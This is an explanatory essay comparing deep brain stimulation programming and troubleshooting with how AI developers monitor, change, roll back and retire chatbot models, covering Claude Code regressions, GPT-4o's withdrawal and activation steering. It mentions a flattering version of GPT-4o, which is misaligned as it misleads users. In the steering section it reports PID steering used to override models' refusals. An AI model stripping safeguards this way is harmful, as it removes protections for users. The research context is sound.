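These arguments come mostly from researchers who want more monitoring, and they write less about its drawbacks. A company that followed its users as closely as a DBS clinic follows its patients would hold mental health files on millions of people who never asked for treatment. This seems to be part of why OpenAI's safety summaries are narrow and temporary, but the same limits make them unsuitable for detecting a dependence that grows over half a year.

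### What each kind of follow-up can see

| | DBS clinic | Monitoring of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is followed | A patient the staff know | An account |
| Starting point | Symptom scores from before the operation | Usually none |
| Contact | Scheduled visits | When a user complains or a filter reacts |
| Record | Settings, scores and what the patient and family remember | Potentially every message |
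| Number of people | Dozens to a few hundred | Up to hundreds of millions |
| Comparison group | Difficult to arrange | Easy to arrange by random assignment |

The Colorado psychiatrist had her patients' OCD scores from before surgery, so she could tell how much each had improved. A chatbot company that sees an account send desperate messages in March generally doesn't know how the owner felt in January. Scheduled visits also matter because they take place whether or not the patient thinks anything is wrong.

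The chatbot company has a better record of what happened in between than the psychiatrist, who has to reconstruct four weeks from memory and relatives' accounts. The company may be able to read the exact message where a conversation changed direction. It can also give the same conversation to an older version of the model and compare the answers, whereas a clinician cannot return a patient to last month to try another voltage. But the company's record covers only the conversations, so it does not show that a user has stopped sleeping or lost his job unless he mentions it.

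Research projects have already combined parts of both approaches. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their individual data and answered questionnaires, which provided information that the conversations alone could not. The trial lasted four weeks, about the interval between two appointments at the Colorado clinic.

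## Finding which change did the harm and undoing it

Follow-up can show that a patient or a group of users is getting worse, but it may not show why, because several things have usually changed at about the same time. A clinician or developer who blames the wrong change may adjust a setting that was doing no harm.

### Rival causes of decline after DBS

*When battery exhaustion lets the lame walk* (Sommer, Stiksrud and colleagues, 2015) describes a retired teacher of 74 with Parkinson's disease. Seven years after his operation, he needed a wheelchair outside the house, fell often and could barely make himself understood. His doctors, and at first Sommer's team, mistook this for the progress of the disease. He had come to the team to have the stimulator switched off briefly for dental surgery, and even switching it off did not reveal the problem.

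Five months later his carer reported that he was walking by himself, that his speech was much clearer and that the stimulator no longer responded to his controller. The stimulator's battery had run out. Sommer and colleagues concluded that the current had been reaching the internal capsule and impairing his walking for years.

The patient's movement score improved from 32 to 24 on a scale where 108 is worst. But the two scores are hard to compare, because his daily dose of Parkinson's medication had risen by 18% in the meantime and the disease was progressing. The team implanted a new stimulator but left it off. Within four months he had declined enough that they switched it on, using different contacts.

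Clinicians have at least six explanations to separate when a patient with Parkinson's disease declines:

| Cause | When it tends to show | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly set stimulation | Minutes to days after a change, or for years if nobody checks | Switching the device off for long enough |
| Reduced medication | Slowly, with apathy most common around four months after surgery | Examining the patient with and without medication |
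| Fading implantation effect | Weeks to months after surgery | The date of the operation |
| Disease progression | Mostly over years | Little improvement from any change of setting |
| Changed resistance or a broken wire | Gradual drift, or a sudden loss of benefit | Measuring the resistance at each contact |
| Expectation | Mostly early | A comparison in which the patient does not know the setting |

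The effects of medication are hard to separate from those of stimulation because clinicians adjust both together. This usually takes about six months, according to a report from one American centre, *Comparison of Globus Pallidus Interna and Subthalamic Nucleus in Deep Brain Stimulation*. Parkinson's drugs replace the effect of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in both movement and motivation. Accolla and Pollo (2019), in *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, explain that a patient who moves well enough to stop the drugs may slowly lose drive and pleasure, and then become depressed. By then the clinician has probably changed the stimulation several times, so it is natural to suspect the latest change rather than the loss of the drugs.

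The evidence that reducing medication causes apathy is mixed. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* describes a study of 63 patients in which 34 developed apathy, on average 4.7 months after surgery, and the researchers blamed rapid withdrawal of the drugs. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which apathy increased whether or not doctors had reduced the medication. Some of the apathy may therefore come from current that reaches the non-motor parts of the subthalamic nucleus. If so, raising the dose again would help some patients but not others.

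Hardware can fail without any visible sign. *Impedance Problems and Their Causes* cites measurements on 1,764 leads whose resistance fell over the first six months, and recommends checking resistance at every follow-up visit. A measurement can still point to the wrong part. *Managing Lead Fractures in Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders* describes a 32-year-old man whose neck muscles began to contract after he had been doing pull-ups. Three of the four contacts on one lead showed abnormally high resistance, but X-rays showed no damage. Surgeons replaced the extension wire that connects the lead to the generator, but he did not improve. In a second operation, they found a fracture where the lead met the extension.

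A patient's expectations and family life can affect their mood even when nothing is wrong with the treatment. Accolla and Pollo note that patients often expect too much of a serious operation. Relatives may see the tremor disappear and decide that the patient no longer needs care, even though the patient still has symptoms that others cannot see. Reprogramming would not help with either problem.

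### The order of checks

Talati, Spindler and Halpern (2026), in *Framework for Approaching Patients with Suboptimal Deep Brain Stimulation Therapy Response*, begin by confirming that the patient has a condition, and symptoms, that DBS can relieve. Pozzi, Palmisano and colleagues (2022), in *Troubleshooting Gait Disturbances in Parkinson's Disease With Deep Brain Stimulation*, go into more detail for walking problems. Their advice, together with the routine hardware check, gives this sequence:

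1. Confirm the diagnosis and that the symptoms are of a kind that stimulation relieves.
2. Take the history. Establish when the trouble began, whether it is constant or comes in episodes, and how it relates to the times when the patient takes tablets.
3. Measure the resistance at each contact.
4. Check the position of the lead on a scan, since even a small error can matter.
5. Examine the patient with stimulation on and off, and with and without medication.
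6. Reprogram, and wait up to ten minutes after each change before judging it.
7. Consider an operation to move the lead only when reprogramming has failed.

The fifth step separates the causes best because it gives four conditions to compare. If walking is bad only when the current is on, the current is the likely cause. If walking is bad in all four conditions, disease progression becomes more plausible. Researchers have not agreed how long to leave the device off. Pozzi and colleagues recommend up to 72 hours where possible, but few patients can easily tolerate that because tremor and stiffness return so quickly.

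A wrong diagnosis can lead the clinician to raise the current when it should be lowered, or the reverse. Pozzi and colleagues suggest a higher amplitude for a slow, shuffling walk and a lower one for an unsteady walk with the feet wide apart. Some slow walking, however, comes from current spreading into a neighbouring tract, in which case the clinician should narrow the field.

Pozzi and colleagues cite a review of 50 patients who had walking and balance problems and disappointing results from DBS. Poor stimulation accounted for up to 52% of cases, and reprogramming improved the outcome in 75%. Reprogramming is therefore worth trying, although nearly half the patients had some other problem as well or instead.

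Clinicians in India roughly follow this advice. When Pal and colleagues asked what they do about a poor response, 44 of the 50 chose to review the lead's position on merged scans, and 30 chose to test the contacts again.

### A relapse after a change of pulse width

The same problem arises in psychiatric treatment, where feedback is slower. Beydler and colleagues describe a woman with severe OCD since age 15 for whom psychotherapy, drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had failed. She scored 36 out of 40 on the standard scale and waited seven years for an operation because her insurer would not pay.

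Two months after the operation, the team tested all eight contacts, four on each side, at four pulse widths from 135 to 260 microseconds. They raised the current by 0.5 milliamps every minute and looked for a smile or a lift in mood, but saw only sweating and nausea at higher currents. Testing pairs of contacts gave the same result. A month later the patient's symptoms had not changed. The team then switched on the three lowest contacts on each side at a pulse width of 260 microseconds, reduced the current until the nausea stopped, and left the settings unchanged.

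At her visit five months later, she reported a 25% reduction in her OCD and four to five fewer hours of compulsions a day. On some days she had no symptoms, and her depression had gone. The team had not changed her medication, so a medication change does not explain the improvement, but they did not repeat the formal score. They also found that the left side had been running at 250 microseconds by mistake, and kept it there because she was doing so well.

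Long pulses had nearly drained the battery. She had it replaced with a rechargeable one from a different manufacturer at a hospital closer to home, where a new team took over her programming. To save battery power, the new team shortened the pulses. Within a month her depression had returned and her OCD was much worse. After several months she was spending hours in bed and thoughts of suicide were coming back, so she contacted the first team.

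| Stage | Pulse width | Current | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 250 µs left, 260 µs right | 2.7 mA left, 2.3 mA right | 135 Hz | Marked improvement |
| New team | 150 µs | 7.5 mA | 136 Hz | Relapse within a month |
| First team again | 200 µs | 9.0 mA | 136 Hz | Fewer suicidal thoughts after two weeks, but depression and OCD unchanged two months later |
| First team, lower frequency | 260 µs | Not reported | Lowered; about 100 Hz had stopped nausea earlier | Depression easing and no suicidal thoughts, but OCD unchanged |

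The first team could not simply restore the old settings. When they lengthened the pulse beyond 200 microseconds, the patient had hot flushes and nausea. They remembered from the early tests that a lower frequency had relieved her nausea, so they reduced the frequency and reached 260 microseconds again. Two months later her mood had largely recovered, but her OCD had not.

Pulse width looks like the cause of the relapse, but it was not the only thing that changed. The current, the manufacturer and the clinicians all changed within weeks of one another. The currents are hard even to compare. Taken at face value, the new setting used far more energy on the left side than the old one, if the resistance was the same:

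(7.5² × 150 × 136) ÷ (2.7² × 250 × 135) ≈ 4.7

That makes no sense for a team trying to save the battery. The new device may have reported the total current for three contacts, while the old one reported the current at each. The new setting would then be 2.5 milliamps per contact and use about half as much energy as the old one. Beydler and colleagues do not explain how the two devices report current. If this guess is right, a clinician who copied the number from one device to the other would have set a different dose.

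The case suggests that returning to an earlier setting may not restore the earlier state. The team did not fully test this, because the final frequency was lower than the original. The OCD might also have improved with more time, since the first improvement took months. Beydler and colleagues acknowledge that the early gain might have come partly from the operation itself or from a placebo effect. We can't tell from one patient how often a return to old settings fails.

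### Three changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. After more complaints, Anthropic made high the default again on 7 April.

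On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a fault made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The fault probably also made users reach their usage limits faster. It affected the same two models until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

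Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the models less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made Opus 4.7 as well as the two older models worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The dates fit on one timeline:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Lower effort | Caching fault | Brevity line |
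|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | 22 days | Yes | | |
| 26 March–6 April | 12 days | Yes | Yes | |
| 7–9 April | 3 days | | Yes | |
| 10–15 April | 6 days | | | |
| 16–19 April | 4 days | | | Yes |

Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. The brevity line came six days after Anthropic had fixed the caching fault, but on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed a difference had a more obvious explanation. The changes also affected different users, which hid the causes at least as much as the timing did. Lower effort affected people who kept the default, the caching fault affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and the brevity line affected a third model. To anyone reading the complaints, this looked like a general but inconsistent decline.

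The overlap could have misled a user who left a session open over lunch on 30 March. She might have returned to a model that was both thinking less and forgetting its reasons. If she had raised the effort to high, the forgetting would have continued, and she could reasonably have concluded that effort was not the problem. Anthropic's correction on 7 April also did not stop the forgetting, because the caching fault remained for three more days.

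### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first, it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

The caching fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. It occurred only in stale sessions, so a tester who opened a fresh session would never see it. Two unrelated changes also made it harder to find. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company, and the other altered how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Staff were in effect testing a slightly different product from the one customers had. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its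 models for review. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Several weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm from the brevity line. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

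A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a change reduces the share of coding tasks a model solves from 60% to 57%. A developer who tests each version on a different random set of tasks needs about 4,200 tasks per version, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but a developer with only a few hundred tasks could still easily fail to detect the drop.

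Ablation has a limit too, because removing one line at a time can miss a pair of lines that do harm only together. Testing k changes this way takes k + 1 runs, counting the run with everything in place, while testing every combination takes 2ᵏ. For three changes that is 4 runs against 8, but for ten lines of a prompt it is 11 against 1,024. Removing single lines worked in this case because taking out the brevity line was enough to stop the damage.

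If the DBS comparison holds, overlapping changes should make it hard to tell which one caused a harm, and this case partly supports that. The changes overlapped only briefly, but differences between groups of users made the cause harder to identify. A DBS clinician faces the same problem for longer, because a patient's medication and stimulation change together for half a year.

### What a rollback restores

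Undoing a change is easier for a developer than for a clinician. A developer that has kept the old weights, system prompt and defaults can restore them exactly. A clinician can restore the stimulator's earlier settings but can't return the patient's brain to its earlier state.

| | DBS | Released AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Comes back exactly | Contact, amplitude, pulse width, frequency | Weights, system prompt and defaults, if the company kept them |
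| May have changed meanwhile | Tissue, disease, medication, the patient's mood and circumstances | Saved conversations, users' work, habits and expectations |

Fixing the caching fault stopped the loss of reasoning in later sessions but could not repair software that customers had already written with the faulty version. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which partly compensated them.

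A rollback also takes something away from people who have adapted to the newer version. In April 2025, users had the flattering version of GPT-4o for only a few days before OpenAI restored the older one. When OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o altogether four months later, it affected people who had used the model for over a year.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, without notice to ordinary users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that, according to the release notes, old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept access to it.

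Within a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and by 12 August it was in their menu again. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Some of the anger had a second cause. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman explained that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of launch day, so the new model seemed much less intelligent than it was. Because users lost the old model and received a faulty replacement on the same day, nobody could tell from an angry post on 7 August how much each had contributed.

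Outside researchers have mostly studied the protest through public posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% described an emotional attachment, and some described both. One user said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) had cried all morning. Such posts are evidence that the removal hurt some people, but they do not show how many, because the posts Lai analysed came from only 381 accounts and people write for an audience on social media.

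GPT-4o's return was also incomplete. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users who had campaigned for GPT-4o because of those conversations could select it but sometimes got a different model. OpenAI had a good safety reason for this, given the failures in long conversations about suicide, but users had no way to restore the earlier service.

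### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had improved the personality of later models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of how many people wanted the model. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, petitioners objected that ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o. The Claude Code case supports part of this objection, since most of its users stayed on a default that many of them disliked. Even 0.1% of a service with hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people.

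The protest was larger the second time. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the movement's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about alternatives. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, almost ten each, so a committed minority wrote most of them. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute.

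*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether the later models really were colder, and its title gives the answer. If that is right, users, like patients, can sincerely report a loss but be wrong about what they lost.

By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and campaigners who had first asked OpenAI to bring the model back were asking it to publish the weights or at least not delete them. OpenAI still runs GPT-4o for businesses that use its API, but it will close the last general versions there on 14 January 2027, after three months' notice. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data will close at the same time. The version that ChatGPT users knew best is even harder to recover because, as Wu notes, OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the late GPT-4o in its API. The most recent fixed copy there dates from November 2024.

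OpenAI gave longer notice for some later removals, including 90 days before the o3 model left ChatGPT in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model release notes*). Users have still complained. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were mourning that model and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

Stopping treatment also has an effect in DBS. Beydler and colleagues warn that a patient with OCD will soon relapse when the battery runs down, and that nobody has established how to taper the stimulation. That relapse is the return of an illness the stimulation had held back, whereas a GPT-4o user loses something that may have been a comfort, a working tool or a bad influence. The posts don't show which, so a company that restored the model for everyone who missed it would bring back the bad influences along with the comforts and tools.

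### A procedure for changes

Both fields support much the same procedure for making a change whose effect somebody may later have to trace.

1. Change one thing at a time. The woman with OCD had a new pulse width, current, device and clinical team within weeks, so nobody can say with confidence which one caused her relapse. The rule is expensive for a patient, because three changes that each need three months would take nine. A developer can run them side by side on four groups of users, one of which gets no change, and finish in three.

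2. Log every change, with its date, its reason and the people it reaches. The log should include things that nobody thinks of as treatment, such as a battery replacement, a lower dose of medication or an experiment that runs only on staff computers. Without it, the 250-microsecond setting would have remained a mystery, and Anthropic could not have matched its complaints to three dates.

3. Hold back a comparison group. Anthropic's API customers, whom none of the three changes reached, served as one by accident, and the company has since promised to introduce risky changes gradually. A patient can serve as her own comparison if the clinician switches between settings without telling her which is on. *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study* sets out a trial of this kind for apathy after DBS, in which neither the patients nor the assessors know the order of the treatments.

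4. Keep the old version, and keep enough of it to run. For a model this means the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the defaults together. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, found that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, but a stored copy helps users only if the company is willing to run it. For a patient, the record should give the current at each contact, since another manufacturer's device may count it differently.

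5. Set the waiting time beforehand, according to the slowest effect that matters. The wait may be seconds for stiffness but months for apathy or OCD. Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for a fixed time before wider release. Whoever makes the change should also decide in advance which result would reverse it, because complaints that arrive later are easy to dismiss as normal variation. Acute danger is the exception. If a patient develops suicidal thoughts after a change, the clinician should treat that at once, even if it means changing several things together and never learning which of them was to blame.

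## Handing the adjustment to an automatic controller

Changing one thing at a time and waiting for the slowest effect is careful but slow. To speed up programming, some DBS teams use brain scans or recordings to narrow down the settings they have to test on the patient. Others use adaptive DBS, in which the device adjusts the amplitude in response to brain signals. AI researchers have recently built controllers that set the strength of activation steering in a similar way.

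### Choosing settings from a brain image

In image-guided programming, the clinician uses merged brain scans to pick the contacts that face the upper outer part of the subthalamic nucleus, which is involved in movement, instead of testing every contact.

An early trial showed that the image is not enough by itself. In *Traditional trial-and-error versus neuroanatomical-3D-image software-assisted deep brain stimulation programming*, Pavese, Rodemark and colleagues (2016) programmed ten patients both by trial and error and with image software on the same day. In seven patients, the settings taken straight from the image gave too little relief. Five of these needed more current, and two needed a different contact, usually the one above. After these corrections, the two methods worked about equally well, and the image-guided sessions were still shorter.

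Lange, Steigerwald and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Programming Time and Strong Symptom Control Even in Chronic Course*, ran a longer comparison in Würzburg. Ten patients spent four weeks on settings based on a monopolar review and four weeks on settings based on the image, in random order. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which settings were active.

| | Monopolar review | Image-guided |
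|---|---|---|
| Average programming time | 45 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Movement score after four weeks, off medication (higher is worse) | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Share of the time patients stayed on the settings | 86% | 89% |
| Patients who preferred the settings | 3 | 3 |

The other four patients preferred the settings they had before the trial. Without stimulation or medication, the average movement score was 35.7, so both methods roughly halved the symptoms. Ten patients are too few to prove that image-guided programming is no worse, and Lange and colleagues estimate that a trial would need 44 to do so. They also chose an easy group, since all ten had well-placed leads and were already responding to DBS.

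The image replaced only the search for a contact. Clinicians still raised the current until side effects appeared and then set it 0.5 milliamps lower. The electric fields from the two methods overlapped by only 0.45 on average, where 1 would be complete overlap, yet the movement scores were nearly identical. Several settings may therefore suit the same patient about equally well, which would explain why clinicians with different habits often get similar results.

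### Brain rhythms as a signal

Some newer stimulators can record brain activity through the same lead that delivers the current. In untreated Parkinson's disease, nerve cells in the subthalamic nucleus tend to fire in step, producing a 13 to 30 hertz rhythm called beta activity. It is stronger when the patient is stiff and slow, and both medication and effective stimulation weaken it. Its strongest source tends to lie near the best place to stimulate, so clinicians can use the recording to decide which contacts to test first. Clinicians have not agreed on a procedure, and *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* cites a finding that up to 64% of patients have two separate beta peaks, which makes it harder to choose which to follow.

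Many patients lack a clear beta signal. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reviews detection rates across studies. Some studies found beta activity in 78% to 95% of patients off medication, but recordings during surgery showed it on both sides of the brain in only 47% of 91 patients. The studies define beta activity differently, and the microlesion effect of surgery probably also weakens it. The reviewers advise waiting at least four weeks after the operation before relying on the signal.

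Across patients, beta activity explains about 17% to 20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms (a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45). A controller has to follow one patient through the day, so this comparison between patients is only a rough guide to how well the controller will work. Beta activity is also a poor indicator of tremor, and its links with mood, thinking and sleep are weak and inconsistent.

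### How the amplitude follows the signal

In the most common form of adaptive DBS, the clinician sets two thresholds for beta power (the strength of the rhythm) and two limits for the amplitude. The device then applies a simple rule:

| Beta power | What the device does |
|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | Raises the amplitude towards its upper limit |
| Between the thresholds | Keeps the amplitude where it is |
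| Below the lower threshold | Lowers the amplitude towards its lower limit |

As a dose of medication wears off, beta power rises and the device adds current. When the next tablet takes effect, beta power falls and the device reduces the current. This version responds over minutes. A faster version has a single threshold and responds to beta bursts lasting longer than about half a second.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports ADAPT-PD, the main trial of both versions. It enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both versions spent 30 days on each in random order, without knowing which was active. Participants could then continue on adaptive DBS for another ten months.

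| | Two thresholds | One threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Participants evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Met the trial's goal | 91% | 79% |
| More good "on" time than with constant stimulation | 22 | 13 |
| Less good "on" time | 13 | 16 |

Good "on" time means hours when symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. Participants met the goal if they lost less than two hours of it a day compared with constant stimulation, a limit the researchers adopted after the trial had begun. The 91% therefore shows that adaptive DBS was seldom much worse than constant DBS, but not that it was better.

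The evidence of benefit is weaker. With two thresholds, good "on" time rose by an average of 1.4 hours a day, but the standard deviation was 3 hours. Participants also knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation, so expectation may account for some of the gain. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that starting DBS often adds three to five hours. They also report that the analysis excluded about a third of the original 68 participants because those participants did not tolerate adaptive DBS or had too weak a signal.

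Energy savings in ADAPT-PD were smaller than earlier work had suggested. The device delivered 11% to 15% less energy, depending on the version and the analysis. A meta-analysis of 19 earlier studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, had estimated a saving of about 55%. Recording the signal can raise power use by up to about 15%, so the battery may not last any longer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two adaptive algorithms in February 2025. According to the University of California, San Francisco, one of them builds on work by its neurologist Simon Little. Medtronic, which makes the device, says adaptive DBS had previously been available to patients only in Japan.

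Another UCSF project used a different signal. When a patient's medication is working, cells in the nucleus can lock onto the stimulation and produce a faster rhythm, called gamma, often at half the stimulation frequency (65 hertz for stimulation at 130 hertz). Gamma is a useful alternative to beta because effective stimulation suppresses beta activity, which weakens the signal the device reads. In a small blinded crossover trial, personalised control by gamma reduced the time patients spent with their most bothersome movement symptoms without worsening others. *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Hahn, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), also from UCSF, followed two patients for a year with long-term maintenance of the algorithm in mind.

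### What the clinician still has to set

The approved system initially adds work, because a clinician must first find good constant settings, then choose the signal, its thresholds and the amplitude limits. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for eight patients in Berlin whose constant stimulation had already been optimised. It took an average of 7.8 further visits (range 4 to 13) to reach a satisfactory adaptive setting or give up.

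The beta signal caused much of the trouble. Three of the 16 sides of the brain showed no beta peak while the patients were on medication. In four patients, the team read the signal from only one side. The manufacturer suggests placing the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of a patient's daytime beta power, but the final upper thresholds varied fourteenfold, from 225 to 3,160 in the device's units. At the first follow-up, the amplitude was stuck at one of its limits on 6 of the 16 sides. On three sides, beta power drifted over several days, so a threshold that had worked one week no longer worked the next.

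Thresholds from the clinic also did not always work at home. For one patient, the team based them on only a short recording from a clinic session. They were too high, so the device stayed at its lowest amplitude while he still had symptoms. Pinto similarly found that a steering strength from chat tests did not suit the same model working as an agent.

Once set up, the controller could vary the amplitude only within a narrow range, 0.3 to 1.0 milliamps wide and centred near the old constant setting. Patients' average rating of their well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7, and six of the eight stayed on adaptive DBS, but the patients knew which mode they were in. One patient had stopped before the set-up was complete because the extra visits were too much trouble for the benefit he expected.

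These results support the prediction that automation moves the calibration problem to the signal, except that the clinician still does nearly all the earlier work and now has to calibrate a measuring instrument as well.

### The search for a psychiatric signal

Psychiatrists would gain more from an automatic controller, since their patients' symptoms change slowly and appointments are weeks apart. But they have no equivalent of beta activity to guide it. In 2019, Provenza and colleagues proposed theta activity, a slow rhythm of about 4 to 8 hertz, as a candidate for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Theta rises briefly after a person makes a mistake, and the brain's electrical response to errors tends to be exaggerated in people with OCD. Researchers saw a similar rise when they provoked patients' symptoms, and stimulating the nucleus accumbens, a common target for OCD, reduced it. A device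 might therefore add current when theta rises, but in 2019 nobody had shown that an algorithm could reliably detect such changes from moment to moment.

The same rhythm can also mean different things in different parts of the brain. In the Taiwanese patients with Parkinson's disease, a rhythm in nearly the same band was strongest just below the contacts that had caused hypomania. A controller that added current whenever it detected strong theta could help the patient at one target and harm the patient at another.

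Provenza and colleagues also expected the right speed of control to vary. Brain states linked to doubt during a decision may last less than a second, anxiety may rise and fall over minutes, and depression or mania may develop over days. They expected the signals to shift over time too, so the detection algorithm would need frequent recalibration.

Progress since then has been mostly in finding signals. A 2024 paper that Koeglsperger and colleagues cite reported that disruption of a regular pattern in brain activity predicted which OCD patients responded to DBS. A psychiatrist could use that signal to judge whether treatment is working, but it does not specify how a device should adjust stimulation in the next minute. In August 2025, UCSF described trials that were still looking for signals in OCD and testing personalised stimulation. It also described Sarah, a patient with severe depression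 whose symptoms lifted after she received a personalised system in 2020. A single patient without a comparison cannot show how much the automatic adjustment contributed. In April 2026, Koeglsperger and colleagues still called adaptive DBS for non-motor symptoms exploratory. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that the FDA has approved adaptive DBS only for Parkinson's disease.

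### Steering as a feedback controller

A feedback controller compares a measurement with a target and acts on the difference, called the error. The simplest kind, a proportional controller, corrects by a fixed multiple of the error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common steering methods have this form. In these methods, the error at layer k, written r(k), is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted one. The multiplier is the steering strength.

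Proportional control has a known weakness. A heater that gives heat in proportion to how cold the room is will stop short of the target on a winter day, because it needs some remaining cold to keep running. Engineers often add two more terms. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small error that persists gradually produces a larger correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps any overshoot. Applied to steering, the three terms give the vector that is added at layer k:

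u(k) = Kp × r(k) + Ki × [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd × [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers that the researcher chooses. Suppose the errors at three successive layers are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 along one direction, with Kp = 1, Ki = 0.1 and Kd = 0.05. The correction at the third layer is

0.5 + 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.6) + 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.655

whereas a proportional controller would add only 0.5.

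Nguyen and colleagues tested PID (proportional, integral and derivative) steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The share of toxic answers fell from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama3-8B. The best comparable method without the integral and derivative terms reached 0.7% and 1.2%, and the difference for Gemma2-2B was within the variation between runs. They also used PID steering to override refusals in models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and it beat the standard method by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points in the five models they highlight. In a further test, they used it to change the style of generated images. They chose the three multipliers by hand, one at a time, and acknowledge that this may miss the best combination.

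PID steering resembles adaptive DBS less than the word "feedback" suggests. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer within the model, not from minute to minute. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) adds that PID steering computes its corrections beforehand from example texts, so the request being answered doesn't affect them. In that respect it is closer to constant DBS with a more carefully chosen setting.

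Their own method measures the live activation. At each layer it calculates how far the activation x points in the wanted direction v, compares this with a target s, and adds

u = (s − v·x) × K × v

where K is a matrix computed in advance from how each layer passes changes on to the next. If the activation is already at the target, the method adds nothing. The table gives the share of toxic answers in their tests.

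| Model | No steering | PID steering | PID with a live target | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.7% | Not tested | 0.3% | 0.2% |

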